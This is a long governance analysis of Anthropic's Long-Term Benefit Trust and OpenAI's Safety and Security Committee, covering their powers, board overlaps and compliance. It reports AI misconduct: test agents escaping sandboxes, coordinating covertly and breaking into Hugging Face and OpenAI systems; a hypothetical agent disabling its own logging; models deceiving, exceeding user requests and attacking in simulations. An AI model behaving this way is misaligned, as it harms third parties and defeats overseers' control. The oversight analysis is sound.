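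Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Trust's rules aim for both independence and "a close working relationship" with Anthropic. Bernanke is also due to contribute to the company's economic research. Such work lets a trustee see more of the company than formal requests would, but may make it harder to confront people who have become colleagues.

The most specific claim about the trustees' influence is that they encouraged the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The claim comes from unnamed sources. Even if it is true, the trustees may have encouraged a plan that management already favored. The episode would be good evidence of influence only if executives had leaned toward a wider release and the trustees had persuaded them otherwise.

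Anthropic also says the Trust has provided "impartial oversight" of its public benefit mission since early in the company's history. This claim deserves little weight because it comes from the company being overseen. The warm farewells from Bahl and Robinson also deserve little weight, since Anthropic published them in its own announcement.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, used to commit the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026 and has kept to that position since. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

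Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes "in consultation with" the Trust, so the board had to hear from the trustees but did not need their consent. It is not publicly known whether the trustees supported the change, opposed it or said little.

The trustees were in a weak position to resist. The only three serving that month were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, who had just joined. Directors elected by the Trust made up at most half of the board. The trustees could still have threatened to use their new right to a fourth seat, or to replace the directors they had already elected. Instead they left Kreps and Hastings in place and added Narasimhan in April.

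This evidence shows at most that the trustees went along with the decision. They may have had good reasons. A company that pauses alone can lose its lead to a less careful competitor, and under the Trust's purpose, trustees are meant to balance interests rather than always choose the most cautious option. But this was the clearest case so far of Anthropic loosening a promise about extreme risks, which the Trust exists to address, and the public still has no statement of the trustees' reasons.

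### Approving the founders' share

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the plan on September 25. Bernanke, Shah and Fontaine were then the only trustees, and Kreps's seat on the board was empty.

The change needed a new charter, which the board had to approve. Three of the six directors then serving were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director. The chief executive could usually break a tie, but loops notes that he cannot do this when he has a conflict of interest, and a vote on his own voting power looks like an obvious conflict. If all six directors took part, the plan therefore almost certainly needed support from at least one of the other three, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

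However, the trustees cannot instruct those directors, so Hastings could have approved the founders' share without the trustees' agreement. The trustees might have received advance notice of the change.

The trustees probably had a more direct say over the employee vote. Business Standard reported that Anthropic planned to give employees a special class of stock that could break ties on some corporate issues, which suggests that the employees' role in choosing one of the Trust's directors was new. If it was, the new charter took away part of the Trust's power, and Delaware law normally gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on an amendment that reduces their rights. The Trust is the only holder of Class T, so the trustees would have had to consent unless an earlier agreement had already settled the matter.

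That would make it the trustees' most consequential act that can be inferred from the public record, and it would have weakened the Trust. The trustees may have received something in return, or judged that founders who care about safety were a better safeguard than ordinary investors. Their reasons matter a lot because the founders' share, which protects the company from stockholders who want faster releases, also protects the chief executive from everyone except the Trust.

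### Why the lack of conflict proves little

No trustee has publicly opposed Anthropic's management, and there is no public sign that the Trust has removed a director against their will. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the Trust settles disputes privately or never raises any.

Three years without a public clash between trustees and management are only weak evidence that the trustees are passive. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that influential trustees would clash publicly with management in one year out of ten, and that passive trustees never would. Influential trustees would then have about a 73% chance of going three years without a public clash. Someone who began by thinking the trustees equally likely to be influential or passive should raise their estimate of the chance that the trustees are passive only from 50% to about 58%.

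The trustees and the company may also simply have agreed so far. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Until then, one would expect the trustees to agree with the company, since they were chosen, at first by the company and later by one another, partly because they share its mission.

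More information about routine activity would not help much. Passive trustees can meet every week too. The useful disclosures are about events that would look different if the trustees had influence:

- Anthropic could publish how many information requests the trustees made, how many it refused, and whether the trustees pursued the refusals.
- The trustees could list the decisions on which they advised against management's first proposal, and what happened next. The list should include cases where they lost.
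- They could publish their advice on the pause commitment and their vote, if they held one, on the new charter.
- After a serious incident, they could state when they learned of it and what they asked for. Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, which would be a good place to start. Another is METR's critical outside review of the company's risk report in October.
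- They could explain long vacancies, and let departing trustees publish their own statements without the company's involvement.

Anthropic could reasonably object that executives will be less candid with trustees who publish every disagreement, but delaying publication would solve most of this problem. The Federal Reserve releases minutes three weeks after its interest-rate meetings and full transcripts after about five years, and Bernanke worked under those rules for eight years as its chair. The trustees already have somewhere to publish, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, sets aside two pages at the end for their commentary.

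## Reading the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can itself order a halt to a dangerous release, whereas Anthropic's trustees can stop one only by changing the board. The Committee acquired this power in stages between May 2024 and October 2025, and OpenAI has not published the documents that define it most precisely.

### From advice to a release veto

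In its original form, in May 2024, the Committee could only advise, and Altman was a member. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it through a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, after which it reported to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. Altman was still on the Committee when Kolter joined that summer.

The review led to a new Committee in September, announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman, Taylor and the staff experts were no longer members.

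Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that the Committee could now delay launches as well as give advice. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that the Committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. This wording leaves unclear whether the Committee's four directors could hold up a model that the rest of the board wanted to release. A written consent that the board signed on September 15, 2024 presumably settles this, but it has not been published.

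Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board managed the whole enterprise, so a committee of that board could give the business orders. The restructuring that month created a for-profit company with its own board. The Committee remained with the nonprofit, now the Foundation, so it needed a way to exercise authority over a separate corporation.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware made sure it got one. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI wanted neither to object to the restructuring. Under Delaware law, as the Delaware Department of Justice explained, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

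### How the Committee reaches the company

The agreement with the California Attorney General required the company and the Foundation to sign a contract directly giving the Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general receives a copy of the contract and any material amendments, but the public does not.

The other route is through the Foundation's special Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. If the company ignored the Committee, the Foundation's board could enforce the contract or replace the company's directors. The Committee's power in a serious dispute therefore depends on the Foundation's willingness to back it.

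Other stockholders can remove the company's directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a rule in the company's charter that lets two-thirds of the stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every share has one vote and the Foundation resists, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. They also could not choose the replacement. The threat is fairly remote for now, but directors elected by Anthropic's Trust do not face it.

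### What the Committee can require

The Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model or system, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Both the California agreement and Delaware's terms include the power to halt a release.

The Committee's power to decide that OpenAI's safety rules missed something matters a good deal, because an overseer who could only check compliance would have to pass any model that met the rules. The rules set thresholds, and a model that reaches a given level of dangerous capability needs certain protections before release.

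The California agreement gives the Committee both an approval right and a power to halt. A release that needs approval waits until the Committee says yes, while one the Committee can only halt goes ahead unless it acts in time. For a committee of busy part-time directors, this difference may be the most important detail in the arrangement. The agreement ties the approval right to "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so understanding that right requires the 2024 consent, which is unpublished.

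The company directors' duty on safety and security supports both powers. On these issues, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The duty covers everything Committee members do in that role. The Foundation is a large stockholder and could gain from a release, but on a literal reading the duty bars the Committee from considering those gains.

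### A release, step by step

Suppose OpenAI has built a new coding agent. It falls below every formal threshold, but in a few tests it switched off the logging of its own activity.

1. **Staff assess the risk.** OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, staff must record why the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework does not identify who then approves the release. For that it refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's older safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that those rules predate the restructuring and do not mention the Committee's power to require safeguards.
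2. **Management briefs the Committee.** OpenAI promised in 2024 that company leaders would do this for "major model releases". It has published no definition of "major". If management treats the agent as an update to an existing product, the Committee might never hear about the logs.
3. **The Committee decides.** It can let the release go ahead, ask for more tests, require a fix or call a halt. OpenAI has published no quorum, no deadline and no rule for what happens if the members do not reach a decision.
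4. **Management disagrees.** It might argue that missing logs are a reliability problem, which engineers can fix after launch, and that the Committee has no say over reliability. Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can tell who would settle that argument.
5. **The company releases the agent anyway.** The Committee would then have to turn to the Foundation's board. It could presumably still require safeguards on a model already in use, since its role extends to deployment, but whether it could order the company to withdraw the model is less clear.

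The example also leaves out internal use, which may matter more than the public launch. OpenAI could use the agent in its own research for months before selling it. The Committee's oversight of "model development" as well as deployment ought to cover this use. But the halting power refers to a "release", and a company lawyer could argue that internal use is not one.

### What counts as "safety and security"

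The fullest public description of the Committee's job is "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls. Nearly every power the Committee has depends on this phrase, and OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the wording. Read narrowly, it would let the Committee approve the procedure for testing models while management makes each decision under that procedure. Because the Committee can veto releases, the narrow reading can't apply to them, but it could still apply to a decision to start a training run or to move computing power away from safety research.

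The mission-only duty applies to safety issues "including in connection with all actions and decisions" of the Committee's members, so the Committee can arguably bring a subject under the duty by acting on it. But the Committee's approval right covers only company actions that relate to safety and security, so the company could reply that the Committee should not have taken the subject up.

A model's ability to help with biological weapons is a safety issue on any reading. Lobbying against a safety law probably isn't, and Not For Private Gain criticized the duty in 2025 for not explicitly covering it. The hard cases are commercial choices with safety consequences, such as a military contract, or a training method that makes models cheaper to run but harder to monitor. The Committee is powerful if it decides which of these choices count as safety issues, but if management decides, the company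 can avoid the Committee by describing a problem differently.

In 2024, OpenAI promised a single safety framework that the Committee would approve. Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI's lawyers run the update process and present material updates to the Committee "for oversight". The 2024 promise may still apply to the Preparedness Framework, but the Committee has no stated right to refuse changes to the 2026 framework, which carries penalties under California law.

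### Information and staff

Kolter can attend meetings of the company's board and its committees, without a vote, and see the papers their directors receive. This is a strong right, but it depends on what management chooses to send the directors, and it gives him no access to a worrying test result that never reaches them. Only Kolter, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee, has this right. Other members depend on him, on their own seats on the company's board, or on management's briefings.

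The clause on resources goes further than anything publicly known about Anthropic's Trust. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research, models and services it reasonably needs for the mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

This right belongs to the Foundation, not the Committee. Kolter cannot demand ten engineers on his own authority, and would have to persuade a board made up mostly of the company's own directors. Engineers on loan would still have their careers at the company, which gives them some reason to be lenient with it. The Foundation could instead hire its own experts, though no clause requires it to. It could afford them, with a stake that Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in 2026. In 2025 the group called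 it unrealistic to expect part-time directors, working alone, to oversee a company with thousands of employees.

### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI argued that separate boards would lead to "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who serve on both boards know the business well, and two boards that disagreed could leave nobody clearly in charge during an emergency.

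But the arrangement makes it harder for the Foundation's board to enforce the Committee's decisions. If the company defied the Committee, the board would have to enforce a contract against a company that most of its members also direct, or dismiss company directors, most of whom also sit on the Foundation's board. The California agreement is a small example of this overlap, since the deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed it for the nonprofit.

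On paper, the overlap should do little harm on safety questions, because a person has the same duty to serve the mission as a company director and as a Foundation director. The overlap causes trouble earlier, when somebody has to decide whether a question is about safety. A director who has helped the company plan a launch, and knows what a delay would cost, is also not well placed to take a fresh look at that launch.

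To reduce the problem, the attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, although the company's own chief compliance officer helps give it. They also required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had left Anthropic's Trust in 2024, to its board and to the Committee. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the rule, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had written that one of its directors would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Adding Christiano did not reduce the number of people on both boards, as moving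 an existing director would have. Two more directors had joined both boards in July, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both, unless someone had left in the meantime.

Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, does change the Committee itself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But if the three other members from 2024 still serve, the Committee has five members, and the three who are also directors of the company can outvote Kolter and Christiano.

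The agreements bar the Committee's chair from the company's board, but they set no terms of office and do not require a reason for removing a member. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so the Foundation's board could probably replace most of the Committee by a vote. Unless the unpublished consent forbids it, the board could also put Altman back on the Committee, as long as someone else chaired it.

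The Committee also faces financial pressures. The Foundation has a warrant that entitles it to more stock if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried in 2025 that this would bias the Committee toward speed. The effect may be smaller than the group feared, because a disaster would also ruin a 15-year investment. Still, Anthropic's Trust avoids the problem because its stock carries no claim on profits. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

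OpenAI had not answered questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent when Route Fifty published *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, and Kolter has since testified to formal delays of two models. It therefore goes too far to call the nonprofit's control "illusory", as Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen did when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. But the Committee's legal strength does depend on people who would be on both sides of any serious dispute.

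### If OpenAI breaks a term

If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the state's attorney general, who is outside this circle, can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. But the other party to the agreement is the nonprofit, not the company, so a court order would probably work by making the Foundation use its contract or its stock.

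The attorneys general also have their general power over charities, which covers the overseers' conduct as well as the commitments in the documents. Nobody has a comparable public power over Anthropic's trustees. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such a case would be hard to prove without a record of the Committee's reasons. The group wanted the attorneys general to insist that the Committee write down its reasons whenever it made an important decision.

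Acting quickly would be harder for an attorney general, who could ask a judge for an emergency order but would first have to know that something was wrong. Senior company staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The agreement does not provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, which is the body most likely to know of a problem.

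The OpenAI Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in its own Class N rights. The 21 days start only once the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objects still has to negotiate or sue.

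The Committee's own powers have a looser version of this protection. OpenAI promised that the Committee would "continue to have" its authority to halt releases. It also promised advance notice of any material change to that authority, but didn't specify how many days. OpenAI could argue that it owes only notice, while the attorney general could answer that abolishing the authority would break the first promise. The drafters plainly thought the Committee might be replaced, because the mission-only clause also covers "any successor committee".

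### Would the terms survive a public share sale?

OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A public sale would not end any of the terms of the California agreement. The Foundation's control lasts as long as it holds its Class N stock, and selling ordinary shares would not affect that stock.

The danger lies in the changes companies make before selling shares. Anthropic rewrote its charter two months before its shares went on the market, which left its founders in control of the general vote. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of stock that vote on directors, or to change its charter in ways that specifically harm the Foundation's rights. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N stock altogether. That board would make each of these decisions, and nearly all its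 members are also directors of OpenAI. The attorney general might have three weeks to respond.

Issuing new shares would also reduce the Foundation's 26% stake. If it fell to 15%, removing a director would take about 78% of the other stockholders' shares, down from 90%. Public investors who had just bought shares in a fast-growing company might also have more reason to try to remove one.

The contract behind the approval right is harder to assess because outsiders cannot check whether it contains a clause about a share sale. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Committee's rights would continue after a sale. The contract may become public if OpenAI files to sell shares, since Anthropic's trust agreement became public only when that company did so.

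## Checking what OpenAI's committee has done

The best evidence of the Committee's conduct is Kolter's sworn testimony on May 12, 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*. In that lawsuit, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of turning the nonprofit into a moneymaking business. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the Committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. Many other times, it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He also said there had been no pushback when the Committee used its authority.

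### Delays before release

No one can document as much for Anthropic's trustees, and the evidence for their best-known intervention comes from unnamed sources. But the public doesn't know which models OpenAI's Committee delayed, for how long, or why. Kolter's description would fit either a two-day wait for a test result or a two-month wait for a new safeguard.

The timing of the two formal requests also matters, because the Committee has had to rely on a contract with a separate company since October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that Kolter said after the restructuring that the agreements with the attorneys general largely preserved powers the Committee already had. If both delays came before the restructuring, nobody has yet tested the contract with a formal request.

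Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that releases wait for the Committee's approval. OpenAI's published documents don't make clear whether they do. If a request for data can delay a model's release, then releases probably wait for approval too, at least for the models that reach the Committee.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because management may respect the Committee or the Committee may ask only for what management is ready to give. Kolter's testimony also suited OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Still, he testified under oath, and a false claim about two formal requests would have been easy to disprove from the company's files. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but that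 outcome is little evidence of how well the Committee works.

Little else is known about the Committee's work on releases. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* reports that in 2024 the Committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A review can mean questioning the staff closely or quickly reading a summary.

### The Hugging Face breach

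In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, in computing environments that were supposed to be sealed off. Agents got out, reached the internet and, looking for the test answers, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

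According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

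Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26. The last row comes from the company's first public statement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have been told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a makeshift message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
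| July 5 | After an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | Leaders of incident response |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack | Executive leadership and Hugging Face |
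| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach | The Committee, by this date at the latest |

OpenAI staff had three chances to act before the break-in. The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the crash eight days later did not, according to OpenAI. The leaders treated the problem as a security flaw in one service and had that flaw fixed. Agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed.

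Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were escaping. One team did know, but OpenAI's account suggests that the information did not get far enough up the company for anyone to connect the signals.

### What management got wrong

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the breach. It also wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. The technical report it published the same day uses the softer "could have".

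The company also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests were meant to measure hacking, so there was a reason to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because monitoring need not change what the model can do.

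These were failures by staff and management, regardless of what the Committee knew. OpenAI has since tightened its rules so that responders are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also working out which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. Its published plan for handling such incidents doesn't set a point at which someone must tell the Committee.

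### When the Committee found out

The first dated sign that the Committee knew anything is from July 21, eight weeks after the team noticed the message board. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role that day and wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the Committee on new controls and how much they slowed research.

OpenAI has not published when it first told the Committee about any of the earlier warnings. Most likely, nobody had passed them on. If the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board, a committee of part-time directors probably did not either. It is less clear whether the Committee knew about the July 5 crash, because a company might tell its board within days that agents had taken control of an internal service. In that case, the Committee could have heard about the crash before the tests resumed or shortly afterward.

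If the Committee knew nothing, it didn't ignore a warning, but it could still be at fault. Its job is to oversee OpenAI's safety and security "processes and practices", which plainly include the process for reporting an escaped agent. A rule requiring staff to tell the Committee of every escape within a day might have alerted it to the problem in May. The Committee may even have had such a rule, which staff then failed to follow. The public record doesn't show whether the rule was missing or staff didn't follow it, and the two failures call for different remedies.

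The Committee's best-known power, its veto over releases, would not have prevented the breach, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To prevent it, the Committee would have had to use its vaguer authority over model development, for example by asking for a halt to the hacking tests on July 5. There is no public example of the Committee doing anything like this.

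Afterward, on July 25, OpenAI shut down all training and use of the prototype. In August it disclosed that it had paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The large run restarted on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI described these as the company's decisions. If the Committee had to approve the restart, that would be the best evidence so far that its authority covers training as well as releases, and OpenAI would have good reason to publicize it.

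The Committee also oversaw OpenAI's review of the breach, as a company spokesperson confirmed in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Board committees normally do this, but it is awkward here because a full review would have to cover why the warnings didn't reach the board. The technical report briefly describes the Committee's role at the end, but not what the Committee asked for or concluded. The outside review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research couldn't fill the gap either, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

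State officials may eventually learn more. Gravestein (2026) recounts in *The great misalignment* that fifteen attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the breach, which should include the Committee's minutes and briefing papers. Without a state investigation, the public has to rely on what OpenAI chooses to disclose. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research group IAPS, argues that the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state AI laws, which in any case require little more than a summary.

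Most of the question about the Committee would be settled by knowing when it first heard of each of the events of late May, June 27 and July 5, and when it learned that the tests had resumed.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These faults were especially awkward because the company expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

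No regulator ordered OpenAI to cancel Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" for that reason and argues that no private company should be making such a choice. It is not publicly known who inside OpenAI made it. A company executive explained the decision, which suggests that management either made it or was willing to take responsibility for it. The Committee may have demanded the cancellation, endorsed it, or only heard about it.

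Even if management acted alone, the Committee could have influenced the result. Executives who expect a veto have a reason to withdraw a weak model before the final review, and OpenAI's executives knew that the Committee had asked for delays before. But they also had other reasons to withdraw it, because OpenAI was two months past an embarrassing breach and launching another model that deceived people could have hurt the company more than missing a date. The shelving is therefore close to neutral as evidence about the Committee. It is good evidence that OpenAI can stop a release even when doing so harms its business, since it came a day before the company's developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

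GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release in early September, may be a better test of the Committee's judgment. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that this was the first model it rated Critical for hacking ability, meaning that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By Kolter's account of the process, the Committee would have given it a final review. Then, on the day OpenAI shelved the next version, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson notes that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the finding harder to interpret but not reassuring. If the Committee accepted that risk, its reasons would reveal more about how it works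 than the shelving of a model that OpenAI itself was willing to drop.

Seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was shelved, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has a section on one form of deception, the kind of problem that had contributed to the shelving. If the practice Kolter described still held in November, the Committee reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. That is an inference from testimony given six months earlier, and no confirmed account exists of what the Committee did with this model.

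### The critics' case in September

Not For Private Gain published its assessment of the 2025 agreements in early September. Five advocates wrote it: Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. They opposed parts of the restructuring and want the attorneys general to press OpenAI harder, but they credit OpenAI in places, including for the two delays.

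The most serious finding is that the Foundation has no known staff for overseeing the company. Kolter testified that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial, and the hires it had announced were for grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether any staff support the Committee, so it's impossible to prove that none do. But hiring even one or two people for the purpose would be easy to announce.

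OpenAI's answer, as far as it has given one, is that safety work belongs in the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. Kolter said about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to live trial coverage on techyes. Duplicating their work at the Foundation would be wasteful.

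This is a fair argument against building a second research department, but a much weaker one against having any oversight staff. All 200 people work for the company that the Committee oversees, and the breach showed how a warning can stop a level or two above the person who noticed the problem. A few staff who reported to the Committee and could read incident logs directly would give it another way to learn about problems.

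Christiano's arrival on the Committee in September helps because he can ask sharper questions than a generalist director could, but someone still has to gather the answers. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

Another complaint was that OpenAI had not named a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment resolved this within days, well before the late October deadline. Announcing it, he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can so far verify very little about the Committee's own behavior and results.

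Their third complaint is that, by their count, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. David Vélez and Robin Vince run companies that are large OpenAI customers. Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora is also a major customer, is the only one of the six known to sit on the Committee.

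OpenAI can reply that Altman is the only director who works for the company, and that the agreements let the company's board judge whether an outside tie compromises a director's independence. Customers also don't always want faster releases. For example, a bank that puts OpenAI's models into its own systems has good reason to want them safe. The ties are probably less of a problem when the Committee votes than they would be if management defied it, because the Committee would then need support from a board on which most members had business with OpenAI.

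### Compliance with the 2025 agreements

Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 commitments. It found the company compliant on five, potentially noncompliant on three and plainly noncompliant on none. Another four were partial, uncertain or not yet due. It presumed compliance on the remaining eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach, and that number is a fair measure of how much outsiders can't check.

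These are the commitments that bear most directly on the Committee:

| Commitment | Grade in early September | Known change by December |
|---|---|---|
| The Committee can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | None |
| A contract gives the Committee an approval right | Presumed compliant | None |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | None |
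| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | None |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | None |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Christiano appointed in September |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | To be determined | First report due; publication unconfirmed |

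The grade on the mission-only duty seems harsh. It rests mainly on the Hugging Face breach, but the duty concerns what directors may consider when they make decisions. Nobody has shown that the directors made any of the decisions that led to the breach, let alone that they made them to benefit stockholders. On-call staff can do great harm by misjudging an alert without anyone violating the duty. The grade on resources is better supported, although the agreement governing them is private and the Foundation may not have asked for more.

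Criticism of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety rules, is better supported. The company promised to review the rules at least once a year, and had last updated them in April 2025. It also planned to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but rated GPT-6 Astra Critical before it had done so. OpenAI (2026) says the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it announced that it would rewrite the rules, and it slowed some training in the meantime. Since OpenAI had said in 2024 that the Committee would approve its safety framework, the delay counts against the Committee as well as management.

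The annual report is the next chance to fill these gaps. The first year since the restructuring is over, but it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has published its first report. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover when and how the Committee had used its powers, what staff and money it had, and what OpenAI told the Committee before the breach. The group also wants to know whether the Committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which would help show how broadly OpenAI interprets "safety and security". The agreements require only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply by writing mostly about the Foundation's grants and saying little about the Committee.

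## Deciding who appoints: public directors required by law

Insiders choose the overseers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, and the OpenAI Foundation's board controls who sits on its Safety and Security Committee. Lawmakers who wanted the public represented inside other private companies have often let someone else choose, such as a regulator, the company's members or the president. Some of these arrangements lasted for decades, long enough for people to see their weaknesses.

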